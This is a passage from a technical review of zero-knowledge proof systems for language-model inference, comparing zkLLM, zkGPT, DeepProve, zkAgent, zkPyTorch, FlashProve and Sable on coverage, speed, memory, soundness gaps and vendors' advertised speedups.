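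zkGPT's input is much shorter than zkLLM's. The rounding counts imply 32 tokens, so zkGPT takes 0.68 seconds per token, while zkLLM takes 0.39 on a model about a hundred times as large. Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100. They argue that zkGPT uses its hardware more efficiently because the A100 is 30 times as powerful. This comparison favors zkGPT, because the A100's rating counts low-precision matrix arithmetic, which is of no use for elliptic curves.

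### How much of a reply the proofs cover

A model writes a reply one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), who present a competing system in *DeepProve*, dismiss both zkGPT and zkLLM as partial. They describe zkGPT as a proof of concept for a single token and say zkLLM deals only with components such as softmax.

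The criticism of zkLLM is too harsh as it stands. Sun and colleagues give a method for every type of operation in a transformer layer and report times for the entire inference. Their published code proves the normalization, attention, feed-forward network and additions of each layer in turn. But they write in the notes to that code that an earlier version served mainly to measure the overhead of each component, so the 803 seconds may be a total of separate measurements rather than the time of one complete run. The code also runs the prover and verifier side by side, and the proof is interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who took part. They say that making it non-interactive would require a systematic redesign. Interactivity is a serious limitation for a system meant to help regulators establish in court what a model produced.

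zkLLM does not prove that the tokens of a reply were chosen correctly. It proves one *forward pass*, a single run of the model over an existing text. Because each token in these models attends only to earlier ones, a pass over a prompt and its reply contains the information needed to score every token of the reply. A proof of the whole reply would also have to show that each token follows from those scores. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, this requires a comparison with the maximum. If it samples at random, the proof also needs a source of randomness that the provider cannot manipulate. Sun and colleagues describe sampling as the last step of a language model but give no protocol for it.

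zkGPT covers less. Its proof starts from the vectors that represent the input tokens and ends with the vectors that leave the last layer, before the model has scored its vocabulary. The verifier needs the model's own table of token vectors to check that the input matches the prompt, and nothing in the proof connects the output to a word. Qu and colleagues also replace GPT-2's activation function, GELU, with a simpler formula whose average error is about 0.005. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rises only from 29.3 to 29.5 after the conversion to integers, but the proof is about this modified model. Zero knowledge is an extension that they say the protocol could incorporate by masking its polynomials.

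zkGPT can fairly be called partial, because it proves the layers' work at all 32 positions but not the choice of any token. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, the code for a rival system, gives zkGPT's speed as about 0.05 tokens per second, which counts each 21.8-second proof as one token. That count is not quite accurate, since one such proof could cover several tokens of a reply if a check on the choice of tokens were added.

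## DeepProve and its rivals: proving whole replies from small models

DeepProve and several of its rivals prove a single forward pass over the finished text. Proving a separate pass for every token of the reply would multiply the proving time by the reply's length.

### One pass for the whole reply

This works because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Before softmax, the model replaces each token's scores for later tokens with a very large negative number, so their weights become zero. With this *causal mask*, later text cannot affect the numbers at earlier positions. If the prompt is "The sky is" and the reply is "blue today", a pass over the whole text gives the same scores at "is" as the pass that generated "blue".

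The prover can therefore take the reply as given and show that each token had the highest score at the position before it. If the server changes "blue" to "green", the comparison at "is" fails because the genuine scores there put "blue" first. If the server changes several tokens, the comparison fails for the first changed token, since everything before it is genuine. This argument assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is the rule DeepProve proves.

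If a prompt has 100 tokens and the reply has 500, proving each reply token separately takes 500 proofs. The first covers 100 tokens, the second 101, and the last 599. A single proof of the whole reply covers those 599 tokens once.

| Work for the prover | 500 proofs | One proof | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times it opens the weights | 500 | 1 | 500× |
| Token positions | 174,750 | 599 | 292× |
| Attention scores per head | 71.5 million | 0.36 million | 199× |

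The saving on the weights matters most for short texts. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that DeepProve took 270 seconds to prove a 64-token prompt and 1,278 seconds to prove 1,024 tokens on the same graphics card. Proving time rose less than fivefold for a text 16 times as long.

An ordinary server also avoids reprocessing the text for each token, by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens. A proof of this method would have to show that every step read the right stored values. Gailly and colleagues avoid it because modelling memory inside a proof takes a lot of computation.

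Estimates that count a separate pass for each token can be far too high. *DiFR* (2025) cites 18 days for proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM, a figure obtained by multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000. But those 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens. If the prompt and reply fit within that length, the proof needs only one pass of about 13 minutes, plus a proof that the tokens follow from the model's scores.

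### What DeepProve proves

Lagrange Labs, a New York company, and researchers at three universities published DeepProve at the security conference CCS in 2026. The server runs an integer model and records every intermediate table of numbers. It then proves the matrix products with sumcheck and the non-linear steps with LogUp-GKR. The proof covers everything from the input tokens to the choice of each next token, including the first and last steps, which zkGPT leaves out.

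Gailly and colleagues cover the operations of two model families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's newer Gemma 3. In GPT-2, each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. For head $h$, the score of token $j$ as seen from token $i$ is

$$S(h,i,j)=\sum_k Q(h,i,k)\,K(h,j,k).$$

Gemma 3 saves memory by letting several heads share the same keys, a design called grouped-query attention. In the formula, $K(h,j,k)$ becomes $K(g(h),j,k)$, where $g(h)$ is the group of head $h$. With eight heads in two groups of four, the group is the first bit of the head's three-bit number, so the multilinear extension of the keys leaves out the other two bits. Lagrange Labs introduced a single "einsum" layer for Gemma 3. Einsum is a notation for products of tables summed over shared indices, and sumcheck handles sums of this kind.

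Gemma 3 also encodes word order differently. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle $\theta$ that grows with the token's position:

$$(x,y)\mapsto(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\;x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta).$$

The angles are the same for every text, so the sines and cosines are public constants and the prover needs only multiplications and additions, followed by rounding. Normalization is harder because Gemma 3 divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, and both the root and the division need lookups. For example, (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13). Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange Announces World's First Zero-Knowledge Proof of Google's Gemma3 Model* reports five to six of these normalizations in each attention block.

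DeepProve makes its commitments on an elliptic curve with a 254-bit field, using HyperKZG, a multilinear scheme related to the KZG scheme in HyperPlonk's prototype. The model's owner commits to the weights once, a setup step that Xia and colleagues measured at 295 to 460 seconds. That is longer than it takes to prove a short prompt.

The prover can also divide the work among machines, which reduces the memory each one needs. Because the server has already recorded all the intermediate values, one machine can prove layer 3 while another proves layer 7. Commitments to the values at the boundaries ensure that neighbouring machines use the same numbers.

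DeepProve's code has at least one gap of the kind that Solberg criticises in zkLLM and zkGPT. Lim and Yong built a system on top of that code in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) and found that the normalization check accepts a range of answers. They have not shown that every answer in the range leads to the same tokens. Their prototype adds no masking, and they do not claim that it is zero-knowledge, so anyone who wants to keep a model's weights secret would need to check whether DeepProve's published code hides them.

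### Speed, memory and accuracy

The GPT-2 in these tests has 124 million parameters, and the Gemma 3 has 270 million. In tokens per minute, the reported rates are:

| Machine | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 desktop processor | 174 | 86 |
| 24-core EPYC server processor | about 128 | 64 |
| 24-core server in the code's README file | 67 | 27 |

At the best single-machine rates, proving a 500-token reply takes 2.9 minutes for GPT-2 and 5.8 minutes for Gemma 3. The distributed mode uses more machines to reach 1,855 tokens per minute, at which rate 500 tokens would take 16 seconds. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The README's rates are about half the paper's for a similar processor, perhaps because they describe an earlier version.

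DeepProve's proving timer starts only after the server has run the integer model and recorded the intermediate values. When Xia and colleagues proved 512 tokens with Gemma 3 on a processor, this preparation took two-thirds of the total time. An integer model can run at ordinary speed on ordinary hardware, so the preparation could be faster, but today a customer would have to wait for both steps.

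Memory is a bigger obstacle to larger models. When the same 270-million-parameter model was proved on a graphics card, main memory use grew from 60 gigabytes at 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes at 1,024. The server in the README has 504 gigabytes. The proofs are also large for an elliptic-curve system. According to Gailly and colleagues, a 512-token proof takes 10.7 megabytes for GPT-2 and 27 megabytes for Gemma 3, compared with about 0.1 megabytes for zkGPT's much shorter text.

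They report that the 12-bit integer version of GPT-2 has a *cosine similarity* of at least 99.6 per cent to the original. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is a weak test for a language model because it can be high even when the model picks a different token. For example, if two candidate tokens score 10.0 and 9.9 in the original and 9.9 and 10.0 in the integer version, the model's choice changes but the similarity is 99.995 per cent.

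Lim and Yong tested their own system more strictly. With DeepProve's general-purpose method of choosing integer scales, the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama produced nonsense, because the numbers carried from layer to layer had only 12 bits. With about 24 bits, the integer model was usable, but its top token differed from the original model's at 15 per cent of 334,705 positions in a standard text.

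### Proving a sample of a larger model

Lim and Yong also have the server prove only part of the computation. The server commits to the values at every boundary between *chunks*, which are roughly half-layers, and is only then told which chunks to prove. It always proves the first and last, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer. For TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks takes 22 per cent as long as proving all of them.

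In this way they ran Llama-2-70B, a model more than 250 times the size of DeepProve's Gemma 3, on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. They proved 5 of its 163 chunks in 21 minutes. Only three of those were chosen at random, from 161 of the chunks, so a server that falsified one of those 161 would be caught with probability 3/161, just under 2 per cent. The result shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but it provides very little assurance about any single reply.

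Sampling also makes the Fiat-Shamir transform risky. If a hash of the server's own commitments selects the chunks, a dishonest server can try new commitments until the selection misses its false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The auditor therefore has to supply fresh randomness after the server commits and accept only one set of commitments per request.

They also extend the saving on weights to requests from different customers. They combined 12 requests into one text, using a mask to keep each request from affecting the others. One proof for all 12 took 182 seconds, compared with nearly 20 minutes for separate proofs.

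### zkAgent: replies that use tools

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the single pass to *agents*, systems in which a language model calls outside tools, reads the results and continues. A single proof covers the whole transcript of what the model read and wrote. A model provider could still invent a tool's answer, so zkAgent attaches a second kind of proof to each answer. If the answer came from a website, the prover shows that the site sent it over an encrypted connection. If a program produced it, a zkVM proves the program's execution.

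A single pass also requires rounding rules that do not depend on later text. If the model set its integer scale by the largest number in the transcript, a large number at the last token would change the rounding at the first token, and so change the scores that the proof has to reproduce. zkAgent derives its scales from the weights alone and chooses them so that an honest prover never fails on an unusual input.

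zkAgent's prover takes 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, or about three and a half minutes in all, and checking the proof takes 0.42 seconds. A later version of the paper, which Xia and colleagues cite, reports a proving time of 0.30 seconds per token. That is slightly faster than DeepProve's best rate for GPT-2, but zkAgent ran on a different processor, a recent Xeon server chip. In one trial with a coding assistant, the whole proof took 100 seconds.

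Wang and colleagues say their prover, zkAgent, is 767 times as fast as zkGPT. This implies that zkGPT would need 307 seconds per token, because it would have to prove the whole text so far again for each new token. In a single pass, zkGPT's published time works out to 0.68 seconds per token position, so zkAgent, at 0.40 seconds, is only 1.7 times as fast per position, and it ran on a newer processor. Nearly all of the 767-fold speedup comes from proving the text once. The same applies to verification, where the baseline of 4,361 seconds is the time to check 512 separate proofs.

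### Tools for converting models

zkPyTorch, from the blockchain company Polyhedra, is a compiler: it takes a model written in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, and turns it into a circuit. It converts the numbers to integers and replaces non-linear steps with lookups. As Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch* explains, it also joins the prompt and reply and proves them in one pass.

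zkPyTorch's reported speed is 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, on one processor core. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take about 21 hours. The speed would be impressive for a model 30 times the size of DeepProve's Gemma 3, but a time per token means little without the length of the text, because part of a prover's work is the same for one token as for a thousand. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published figures by the IT company noze, notes that the zkPyTorch preprint describes no experimental setup. Polyhedra's post *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* reports extending the compiler to Gemma 3 but gives no times.

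The circuits run on Expander, Polyhedra's GKR prover, whose code is public. When Polyhedra announced zkPyTorch, it was still planning to release the compiler's own components. Expander can work with different polynomial commitments, and Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with several of them. The prover took about 14 seconds with two elliptic-curve schemes and 9 seconds with the hash-based Orion. Orion's proof was about seven times as large but took less than half as long to check. The Orion version also used a smaller field, so the choice of commitment may not explain the whole difference. The sumchecks took at least 80 per cent of the proving time in every version.

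JSTprove, an open-source tool from the company Inference Labs, also uses Expander. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the tool on convolutional networks, the older design for recognising images. The tool supports matrix products, convolutions, and two operations that involve a maximum. To prove that $x$ is the larger of $a$ and $b$, the circuit checks that $x-a$ and $x-b$ are not negative and that $(x-a)(x-b)=0$. If $a=3$ and $b=7$, only $x=7$ passes. JSTprove still checks signs and ranges bit by bit, a slow method that other systems have replaced with lookups.

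*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is closer to DeepProve in its aims. It builds proofs for a set of basic operations and combines them for different model designs, so each model doesn't need a new protocol. The proofs are non-interactive, unlike zkLLM's, and Yang and colleagues describe the speed as competitive with interactive systems. Their abstract gives no times or model sizes and mentions no public code.

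### The advertised speedups

Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange’s DeepProve* (2025) advertises proofs up to 1,000 times faster and verification up to 671 times faster than an unnamed "baseline". The gains reported for specific models are much smaller.

| Claim for DeepProve | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Proving 158× faster | convolutional network, 264,000 parameters | EZKL |
| Proving 54× faster | dense network, 4 million parameters | EZKL |
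| Proving 20 to 60× faster | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | earlier language-model provers |

The comparisons with EZKL appear in SourcePulse's *deep-prove by Lagrange-Labs*, a summary of the code's older documentation. EZKL, which compiles neural networks into Plonk-style circuits, is a reasonable baseline for small networks, but a speedup over it on a model with 264,000 parameters is not evidence of a similar speedup on a language model.

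The company's announcements still put the old figures next to the new models. Its Gemma 3 release repeats the 158 figure, and another release, Lagrange Labs (2025), claims "1000x performance advantages" when describing proofs of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma 3. The 671 figure cannot come from a complete language model, because Lagrange Labs published it in May 2025 and, according to Lagrange Labs (2026), first proved a full language model that August. The 2026 release still advertises the 671 figure beside a newer claim of proofs up to 60 times faster. It also promises verification in milliseconds, whereas Gailly and colleagues measured seconds for language models.

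DeepProve's speed advantage over zkGPT on GPT-2 depends on how one counts. DeepProve is 63 times as fast if each zkGPT proof counts as one token, but only twice as fast per token position, taking 0.34 seconds to zkGPT's 0.68. The larger ratio reflects a real advantage for someone who wants a whole reply, but it does not mean that DeepProve's underlying cryptography is 60 times as fast.

The README also claims that proving time is "sublinear" in the size of the model. This cannot be right either, because the prover has to read every weight to open a commitment at a random point. Gemma 3 has 2.2 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and, at the published rates, takes twice as long to prove per token.

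Support for larger models is also less certain than the announcements suggest. The README lists Llama 2 among the models confirmed to work, but the 2026 release describes Llama-class models as still in development. Xia and colleagues could not get a 7-billion-parameter model to run in any configuration they tried.

Inference Labs' publicity also goes further than its paper. Shirin Shahabi, who co-wrote the JSTprove paper, claims in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that the work shows high-speed proofs for "real LLM workloads". But the operations in the paper do not include softmax or normalization, which GPT-2, Llama and Gemma 3 all use.

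## FlashProve: a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prover it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the Gemma 3 that DeepProve handles, but FlashProve can prove its inference on one Nvidia H100 GPU. FlashProve is a zkSNARK, so the proofs also hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) was written by researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and Succinct, including Alessandro Chiesa, one of the designers of the WHIR commitment scheme. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

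### Commit once, answer first, prove later

The provider starts from a public 4-bit version of the weights and turns the model into an integer model, with lookup tables for the non-linear steps. It then encodes the weights with a Reed-Solomon code and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and the same commitment serves for millions of requests. Each client downloads 6.5 megabytes once, then one proof per request.

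The provider sends its reply without waiting for a proof. Separate machines later rerun the integer model on the stored text, record the intermediate values and prove a whole batch of requests together. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the drawback is that a user may act on a tampered answer before anyone notices that it has no valid proof. A later proof also can't stop an attacker from using the answer to smuggle out secrets, because the answer has already been sent.

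The client checks a proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output. This takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should be nearly as fast as a server.

FlashProve's commitment uses secret randomness to hide the weights, so a client can't recompute it from a public file as they could a checksum. Solberg points out that anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model. FlashProve's shows a client that the same weights produced every reply, but the client can't tell from the commitment alone whether they are the weights the provider advertises. An outside evaluator could partly address this by testing the committed model and publishing the results with its commitment.

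The randomness also limits how often the provider can use a commitment. A small example modulo 101 shows why. To hide the number 42, pick a random number, say 17, and commit to values of

$$P(X)=42+17X.$$

Someone who sees only $P(1)=59$ learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret $s$ fits that value with a slope of $59-s$. If they also see $P(2)=76$, they can work out the slope, 17, and then the secret. Adding random coefficients keeps the secret hidden through more openings, but each batch of proofs reveals more positions of the encoded weights, and eventually there are too few random coefficients to keep the weights hidden.

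Solberg gives FlashProve's limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. One card would need nearly five years to prove that many, while a thousand cards would use up the commitment in less than two days. The provider would then need another 39 minutes to make a new commitment, which every client would have to download. For a large service, this is a minor inconvenience compared with the work of proving.

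### How much of it is sumcheck

Solberg describes FlashProve as a collection of *interactive oracle proofs*. In such a proof, the prover may send tables far too long for the verifier to read, and the verifier looks up a few entries of its choice. Merkle trees and the Fiat-Shamir transform turn this into a SNARK. A *proximity test*, such as BaseFold's folding test, shows that a committed table is close to a valid codeword. FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge version.

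Sumcheck fits the same framework, and the obvious place to use it in a language model is for matrix products. But Solberg's summary does not break the protocol down by operation, and several of the other tasks, including lookups, can be done well without sumcheck. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) groups the system with the hash-based proofs of Starknet, StarkWare's blockchain network. FlashProve is therefore weaker evidence for sumcheck than zkLLM or DeepProve, whose published protocols show where each sumcheck is used.

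The arithmetic uses the *Goldilocks* field, the integers modulo $2^{64}-2^{32}+1$, whose elements each fit in one 64-bit machine word. The field is large enough for a neural network's sums. A sum of 16,384 products of signed 16-bit numbers has magnitude at most $2^{44}$, which is far below the Goldilocks prime but could wrap around many times in a 31-bit field.

### Paying for 16 billion parameters out of 400

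Maverick is a *mixture of experts*. In some of its layers, the single feed-forward network of an ordinary transformer gives way to 128 alternative networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks one of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared expert. Write $x_t$ for the vector of token $t$, and let $M(t,e)$ be 1 if the router sends that token to expert $e$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer computes

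$$y_t=E_{\text{shared}}(x_t)+\sum_{e=1}^{128}M(t,e)\,E_e(x_t).$$

Of the 128 terms, 127 are zero, and the server never computes those. Over the whole model, a token uses 16.15 billion parameters, or 4 per cent of the total. FlashProve's prover likewise records only the experts that ran, so most of its work grows with the number of active parameters. Solberg's comparison supports this, since FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does on models that use all their parameters for every token.

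The prover must also show that the router chose correctly. If the router scores three experts at 1.2, 3.4 and 0.7, the token has to go to the second. Without this check, a dishonest provider could send tokens to whichever experts it chose and produce text that the real model would never generate, even with genuine weights. The proof does not reveal which experts ran.

The idle experts must still be stored. The weights take up 232 gigabytes, nearly three times the capacity of an 80-gigabyte H100, so the machine keeps them in main memory and loads one layer-sized segment onto the card at a time. Loading all the weights once takes about 4 seconds at 64 gigabytes per second, the most that the card's connection can carry in one direction. In total, the machine needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype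 for MoE models*, or about 260 according to Solberg. Either amount is ordinary for a server with an H100, though large for a desktop computer.

Batching matters more for a mixture of experts than for other models. A single request of 1,024 tokens gives each expert in a layer only eight tokens on average, so the GPU loads a large matrix for very little computation. A batch of 24 such requests raises the average to 192. The requests in a batch also share the openings of the weight commitment.

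### The measured speeds

All the tests used one H100, 24 processor cores and requests of 1,024 tokens.

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 s | 17 |
| 24 | 223 s | 111 |
| 64 | about 530 s | 123 |

The project's performance guide, which Razzaq cites, warns that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards. The times for 1 and 24 requests fit a fixed time of about 51 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. At that rate a batch of 64 would take 510 seconds, which is close to the actual time, so a batch of 24 already gets most of the benefit of batching. Loading the weights can explain only a small part of the 51 seconds unless the prover makes many passes over them. Work on the weight commitment, which covers all 128 experts in a layer whether or not they ran, probably explains more.

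FlashProve takes 0.009 seconds per token at the batch-24 rate. zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Maverick uses per token. However, zkLLM ran on an older GPU, with texts twice as long and without batching. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 megabytes per request, about a hundred times the size of zkLLM's but smaller than the 27 megabytes DeepProve needs for 512 tokens with a very small Gemma 3 model.

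To measure the prover's overhead, Anthropic ran Maverick in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with 8-bit floating-point numbers on eight H100s. Proving 24 requests took 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to process them, and 94 times as much as vLLM needed at the heaviest load tested. Most news reports give these figures as "70 to 95 times". The baseline is *prefill*, in which a server reads a whole text in one pass, as the prover does. Servers are much less efficient when they write a reply token by token, so the overhead relative to a complete service would be lower for requests with long replies. However, the ratios leave out processor cores and main memory.

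Anthropic also compares FlashProve with the only earlier proof of the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 智东西 identifies the system that produced it as VerInf, an open-source prover whose developers ran it on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Proving | 14.3 hours | 58 s alone, 9 s in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.8 MB |
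| Checking | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 s on 24 threads |

For a single request, FlashProve is almost 900 times as fast, partly because an H100 reads its own memory about 12 times as fast as a DGX Spark does. The checking times differ by a factor of about 3,700, and hardware explains much less of that difference because both verifiers ran on ordinary processors. This difference also matters more in practice, because hardly anyone would wait 17.7 hours and download 93.6 gigabytes to check one reply.

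Besides VerInf, FlashProve had another predecessor among provers for large mixture-of-experts models. A year earlier, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a SNARK for DeepSeek-V3, which has more parameters than Maverick. Its prover had no GPU version, but according to the paper, one should be several orders of magnitude faster.

### One token per proof

The 111 tokens per second include every token in the text, most of which the customer may have written. By default, a FlashProve proof certifies only one output token, the one that the integer model scores highest after the given text. A batch of 24 therefore certifies 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every 9 seconds.

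An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. As with DeepProve, this needs only one pass, and Anthropic measured no difference in proving time. This test reached 39.1 reply tokens per second, so replies made up just over a third of the text.

The optional setting applies a looser test than "highest score", which is necessary if the server runs the usual floating-point model. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one sample of text and 9.4 per cent in another. In an example of Anthropic's, the floating-point model outputs a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model outputs 8. At the measured rates, a reply of 100 tokens would contain seven to nine mismatches, and a strict test would reject almost every honest reply of that length. The looser test lets honest replies through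 but also gives an attacker some freedom to swap one plausible token for another, and even one swap can matter in a recipe or a line of code.

FlashProve also does not check sampling, so a provider that picks tokens at random could still steer the result. A proof does not show that the reply is complete either. Solberg notes that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one.

A provider could avoid the mismatches by serving the integer model itself and always taking the top token. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that providers don't run their models this way. When the floating-point server and the integer model disagree, an honest provider cannot produce a proof. The missing proof leaks information, because whether the two models disagree depends on hidden values inside the network. Song argues that, over enough requests, an outsider can use this leak to learn something that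 zero knowledge should conceal.

Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is an independent researcher's project. It leaves the floating-point server unchanged, commits to a record of what the server computed, and proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for normal rounding error in each. In calibration tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. However, its guarantee is much weaker. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song considers such fine-grained cheating unlikely because the provider would have to keep two models loaded to save less than half the work. That argument is reasonable for a provider trying to save money, but it doesn't apply to an intruder who wants to change a few tokens.

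FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together rules out most current uses of language models, whose context windows run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. It also restricts an application that Anthropic proposes, in which a developer would prove, before releasing software, that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. One H100 could prove that many tokens in about two and a half hours, but they would be split across nearly a thousand windows, each too short to hold a typical source file and the model's reasoning about it.

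### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic's team found its design choices hard to audit, so the team stated the protocol's main guarantees as theorems in Lean, a language for formal verification. The theorems cover completeness (an honest prover succeeds), soundness and zero knowledge. They concern the protocol that convinces the verifier, whereas the formal work on Jolt and SP1 showed that those systems' tables and constraints describe a processor correctly.

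Others have begun to do the same. Succinct's VEIL method adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, and its security rested on about 30 pages of delicate argument. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that the company was not comfortable shipping that much unreviewed mathematics, so it turned to formal verification for a stronger check. Song's project includes 28 Lean files with 696 definitions and theorems.

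Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to confirm that the definitions mean what they should. For instance, if the Lean description of Maverick left out the router, the soundness theorem could be correct even though a provider could choose the experts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Anthropic supplies a visual tool to help people read the Lean statements, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree.

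FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but a proof in Lean shows that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but this does not rule out a specially constructed false proof that only the C++ program would accept. In a serious dispute, the parties could run the Lean verifier.

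The prover has no such fallback. It is a program written in C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics cards. According to 智东西, AI wrote this code from the Lean protocol, and nobody has proved that the two match. This hardly matters to clients, because soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one. But the provider relies on the prover to keep its weights secret. If a bug made the prover hide two weights with the same random number, 17 in the example above, the two values at $X=1$ would differ by exactly as much as the weights do, and the proofs would still pass every check.

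The Lean proof of zero knowledge also applies only to requests proved one at a time. For now, a company that wants machine-checked secrecy for its weights must accept 17 tokens per second instead of 111 and still audit the prover by hand.

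## Sable: bit-exact proofs of 32-billion-parameter models

Sable, which Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai published in the same month as FlashProve, proves every token of a reply, bit for bit, from models with about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve proves an integer model, but providers usually serve a floating-point one, so its check of a full reply has to tolerate some disagreement between the two. Sable removes the disagreement by requiring the provider to serve the integer model itself.

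### Why one prompt gives many replies

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Servers constantly change the order in which they add numbers. A GPU with few requests to process may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, but with many requests it gives each sum to one core. The result for one customer therefore depends on how many others are using the server.

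Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, set to always pick the highest-scoring token. The model gave 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the reply.

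A model's accuracy can also vary with the hardware it runs on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

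Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies by using GPU code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such code to SGLang, a program for serving language models. The code makes matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower and, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), still ties the results to one type of GPU. *TOPLOC* instead tolerates small differences. It stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens, and a verifier with its own copy of the model can check that its values approximately match.

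Integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows. So a server can split the sums in any way, and a prover doesn't have to reproduce the quirks of any particular GPU.

### A model with one right answer

Sable's integer model stores each token's vector as 24-bit integers as it passes from layer to layer. Before a matrix product, the model divides the vector by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127, then rounds. For example, it divides (300, −50, 1000) by 8 and rounds the result to (38, −6, 125). The weights are also 8-bit integers, so the model computes the sum of the products exactly and rounds it only once, at the end.

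The proof must also cover the choice of 8 as the divisor. A prover that could divide by 16 instead would get (19, −3, 63), and enough such changes could lead to a different reply. The prover therefore has to identify an entry that would not fit with the next smaller divisor, 4. Here that entry is 1000, since 1000/4 is 250. The prover has no freedom in softmax either. The model subtracts each score from the highest one in its row and looks up the exponential in a table with one rounded value per input, whereas zkLLM accepts any weights that add up to about 1. Solberg proves that the constraints accept exactly one result for every operation.

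Random sampling is also exact. The client sends a random number with its request, and the seed is a hash of that number, the prompt, the sampling settings and the commitment to the model's weights. Suppose three candidate tokens have weights of 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, and the seed gives 0.62 for this position. Multiplying 0.62 by 10 and dropping the fraction gives 6. The first token covers the numbers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 and 9, so the model has to output the second. A provider could still refuse requests until a client's number gave a seed it liked, so clients should count refusals.

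The proof also covers the stopping rule. No stop token may appear before the end of the reply, and the last token must be a stop token unless the reply has reached the agreed maximum length. A reply cut short before that length therefore fails verification, unlike in FlashProve. The client must see the whole input, including any instructions the provider adds before the prompt. Many commercial services prefer to keep those instructions secret.

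A few inputs could push a number outside its permitted range, where the integer model has no defined result and an honest prover has to abort. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights could run a more targeted search.

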